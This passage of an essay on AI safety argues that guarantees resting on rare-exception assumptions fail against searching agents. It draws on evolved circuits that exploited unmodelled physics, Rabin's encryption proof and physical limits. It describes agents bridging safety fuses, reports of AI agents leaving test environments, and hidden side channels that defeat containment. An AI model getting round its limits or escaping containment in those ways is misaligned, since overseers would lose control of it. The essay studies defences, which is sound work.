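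Engineers can set much tighter limits by building them into a machine. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of a concept as ambiguous as "harm" will be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced bounds that don't depend on the state of the software. For example, if a robot's motor runs on 24 volts through a 5-amp fuse, it can't draw more than about 120 watts for long, whatever its program does.

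A fuse that limits a robot's motor to 120 watts does not by itself limit the harm the robot can do, because energy can be stored and then released quickly. In one minute, the motor could in principle lift a 100-kilogram weight by about 7 metres. If the robot then lets go, the weight reaches the ground in little more than a second with all the energy that the motor took a minute to supply. This can happen even when the fuse works perfectly, so the engineer also needs to limit stored energy.

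## Capable AI agents as disturbing factors

A 5-amp fuse limits the current to a robot's motor only while no current bypasses it. A loose strand of wire might bridge the fuse by accident, and an engineer can estimate how often that happens from records of similar machines. Those records are a poor guide if the robot has hands, a piece of wire within reach and a program that tries out ways to lift heavier loads. Such a program is a simple *agent*, a system that selects actions for their effect on a goal. If it tries bridging the fuse and the motor lifts more, it will tend to bridge the fuse again, whether or not it has information about what fuses are for.

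An agent can also make an assumption fail without interfering with the conditions that protect it. Suppose one back road in a district is icy on winter mornings and most drivers avoid it. A car that took roads at random would seldom be on it. But a route planner that searches for the quickest trip may pick it every morning, because the ice keeps other traffic away. The planner would then make the car more likely to skid, even though skidding is not part of its goal.

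In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that breaches involving advanced models had renewed calls to restrict the technology.

### Weather and opponents

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes two devils a scientist might face. The Augustinian devil is only a measure of our own ignorance, and it doesn't change once we have found it out. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who keeps its policy secret and changes it when we start to discover it. Wiener places nature firmly on the Augustinian side. A physicist can therefore do good work on the strength of her best moments, unlike a chess player, who loses through his worst. The patches of voltage on Gravity Probe B's spheres took years to understand, but they didn't rearrange themselves when the team began to model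 them.

Computer security makes a similar distinction between reliable programs, which have to withstand random faults, and secure ones, which have to withstand an adversary who makes things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time" (Schneier, 2001, *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*). Anderson called the second task programming Satan's computer.

Wiener's distinction is a little too sharp, because living things also overcome defences. Penicillin killed most staphylococci when doctors began to use it, but by the late 1940s many hospital strains were resistant. Variation and selection produced this resistance without any intent on the bacteria's part, and an AI agent likewise needn't be hostile to be a problem. If an engineer puts the fuse in a case, damp and dust no longer matter, but the robot's program keeps trying whatever it can still reach.

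### One condition in a million

Suppose that an assumption fails in one condition out of every million. If each trial picks a condition at random, the probability of meeting at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is one in a million.

| Random trials | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent |
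| 5,000,000 | 99.3 per cent |

A tester who makes a thousand checks will almost certainly find nothing, but a program that makes ten attempts a second can make a million in 28 hours.

Guided search can be much faster than blind search. A lock with six dials has a million combinations, and a thief who tries them in order needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, he can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 60 attempts. Without the click, he has no better method than trying combinations one by one. So an engineer needs to know both how rare the bad conditions are and whether an agent can tell when it is getting closer to one.

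*Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, reports that an AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem, which the program's maintainers have since fixed. If those runs had been independent random trials, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the flaw causes trouble less than about once in 1.7 million runs. That estimate could be correct for random inputs and still give no protection against someone who chooses the input after studying the code.

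The same goes for any hedge that assumes exceptions are rare, such as "normally", because an agent's search can make them common. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ has the same weakness. If the route planner's choices raise ε from one in a million to one in a thousand, the car's chance of getting through an hour without meeting anything its model leaves out falls from 96 per cent to practically zero. As in the Lucas critique, the driving record from which engineers estimate ε reflects choices that the new system may not repeat.

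Some exceptions stay rare whatever anyone does. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that seeks out exceptions to the second law of thermodynamics. It operates a little door between two parts of a gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so that it heats one side without doing any work. Wiener explains that the demon fails because it needs light to see the molecules, and if the light is in equilibrium with the gas, it comes equally from every direction and the demon can't use it to see. Light from an outside source would help, but then the system isn't closed and the law isn't violated. Physicists now usually explain the failure by the energy needed to erase the demon's memory instead of the need to see the molecules, but the law holds on either account. The exceptions stay rare because selecting them uses up whatever one would gain from them, and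 nobody has a comparable argument about icy roads.

### Circuits that used what their designers left out

Thirty years ago, engineers saw a very simple search exploit unmodelled physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an attempt to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Thompson used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire, and limited the search to a 100-cell corner. The circuit had no clock or outside components for timing the tones. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times too fast to be an obvious timer for these tones.

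A string of 1,800 bits specified each design. The computer began with 50 random strings, tried each on the real chip, scored it, and bred the next 50 from the better ones with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other. The search had tried roughly 200,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible designs. But it needed a score that reflected partial progress. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. The successful version rewarded tiny improvements in the average voltage.

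Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without spoiling the result. Only 32 cells mattered, and several of those had no connected path to the output. He suggests that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers normally forbid arrangements in which such effects matter, so that they can treat a cell as outputting only 0 or 1. That cells behave this way is a hedged law, and the design rules are part of its shielding. The search wasn't bound by those rules, so it produced circuits to which the law didn't apply.

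Jon Bird (not the philosopher who wrote about antidotes) and Layzell report a stranger case in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without a capacitor. Half of his 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits that scored well were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory and were not stable oscillators. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each test lasted.

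Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them. A few stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, although the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of search "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour".

They also argue that a simulation couldn't have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides beforehand which influences to include. The same is true of the world model in a safety proof. A verifier could have checked every behaviour of a simulated circuit board without finding the radio, unless someone had thought to include the computers as transmitters.

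These experiments are weak evidence about how often a modern AI agent would do such things. Layzell's scoring rewarded a strong output even if it was noise, so the radio was partly the result of a bad specification. The circuits were also fragile. Thompson's best one scored about 7 per cent worse in another corner of the same chip, and the evolved radio would presumably have failed in a room without computers. An exploit, like a guarantee, can depend on shielded conditions, so defenders can try to disrupt it by varying those conditions. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a trick that worked on only one of them would score badly. He added that this might not succeed, since nobody can test every combination.

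### A valid proof with a false assumption

Cryptographers have the most experience of proving things about opponents. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a way to encrypt a message, written as a number, using a public number n that is the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Rabin proved that anyone with a method for undoing this could also find the primes.

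The argument works even with tiny numbers. Let n be 77 and pick the number 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Given 23, the code-breaking method might return 32, because 32 squared also leaves 23. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. (The method might instead return 10 or 67, which don't help, but a few more tries with other numbers will soon work.)

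So reading the messages is hard if finding the primes is hard, but nobody has proved that it is. Cryptographers believe assumptions of this kind mainly because many able people have tried and failed to refute them. This evidence comes from past searches and may not apply to a better searcher.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another large AI developer. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They report no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the American government's post-quantum standards, which are based on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and don't name the algorithms, so Rabin's scheme is only an illustration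 here.

If an affected system has a security proof like Rabin's, the proof still establishes that the system is secure if a certain problem is hard. Nobody has interfered with the system either. Unlike the ice on the road in the earlier example, a mathematical weakness is there from the start, and the only thing that changes is whether anyone knows about it.

The companies say that in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That seems right, and it makes capable AI useful to defenders too. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hoped in July that, unless AI undermines all the hard problems, cryptographers will end up with real confidence in the ones they rely on.

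### Limiting what an agent can reach

One defense against search is to give the agent fewer things to try. If it can send only three bits, it has eight possible messages, and an engineer can work out the effect of each one. With twenty bits it has more than a million. The limit has to cover the agent's whole working life, because a one-bit answer given twenty times also allows more than a million sequences. The defense also works only if the agent has no channel besides the official one. Layzell's circuits had one official output and no official input from the computers across the room, but they picked up signals from those computers anyway.

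Another defence is to prove safety for every condition in a stated class, without assuming that any of them is rare. A sound over-approximation makes such a proof possible. Even an opponent who picks the worst road that a car's model allows can't push the stopping distance beyond the guaranteed one. The defence then depends on whether the class includes every condition the agent can bring about, such as a steep hill or wet ice.

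The class of opponents that a proof covers can easily be too small. Rabin's proof, for example, covers only an opponent who listens. An opponent who can get the owner to decrypt numbers of his choice can find the primes by following the steps of the proof. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green makes the related point that machine-checked proofs remain highly sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. Tegmark and Omohundro want engineers to model the adversary's abilities explicitly, and they warn that today's AI systems give only a lower bound on the abilities of later ones. Some of the secure hardware they propose would check cryptographic signatures before allowing an action, so its guarantee would also depend on assumptions about which problems are hard.

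The remaining defence is to rely on limits that no agent can change. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their hardware to the laws of physics, since it could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. This overstates how secure the hardware is, because someone with the right tools can alter a chip or make another one without the check, while no tools or materials would let anyone build a perpetual motion machine. That is why they also want a global standard that binds every manufacturer.

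Real physical limits don't have this weakness. A computer 3,000 kilometres away can't reply to a signal in less than 20 milliseconds, whatever it is running, because light takes that long to get there and back. But relying on this limit means assuming that the agent has no copy running nearby.

An agent can defeat a guarantee based on a law of physics without breaking the law. When a robot bridges its fuse, the laws of electricity still hold, and the fuse would still melt if too much current went through it. But the guarantee also assumes that nothing else interferes, which here means that the fuse is the only path for current to the motor, and the robot has made that false. An engineer can make this condition much harder to upset by putting the fuse in a locked room on the far side of a wall, but she is then relying on the wall and on whoever has the key.
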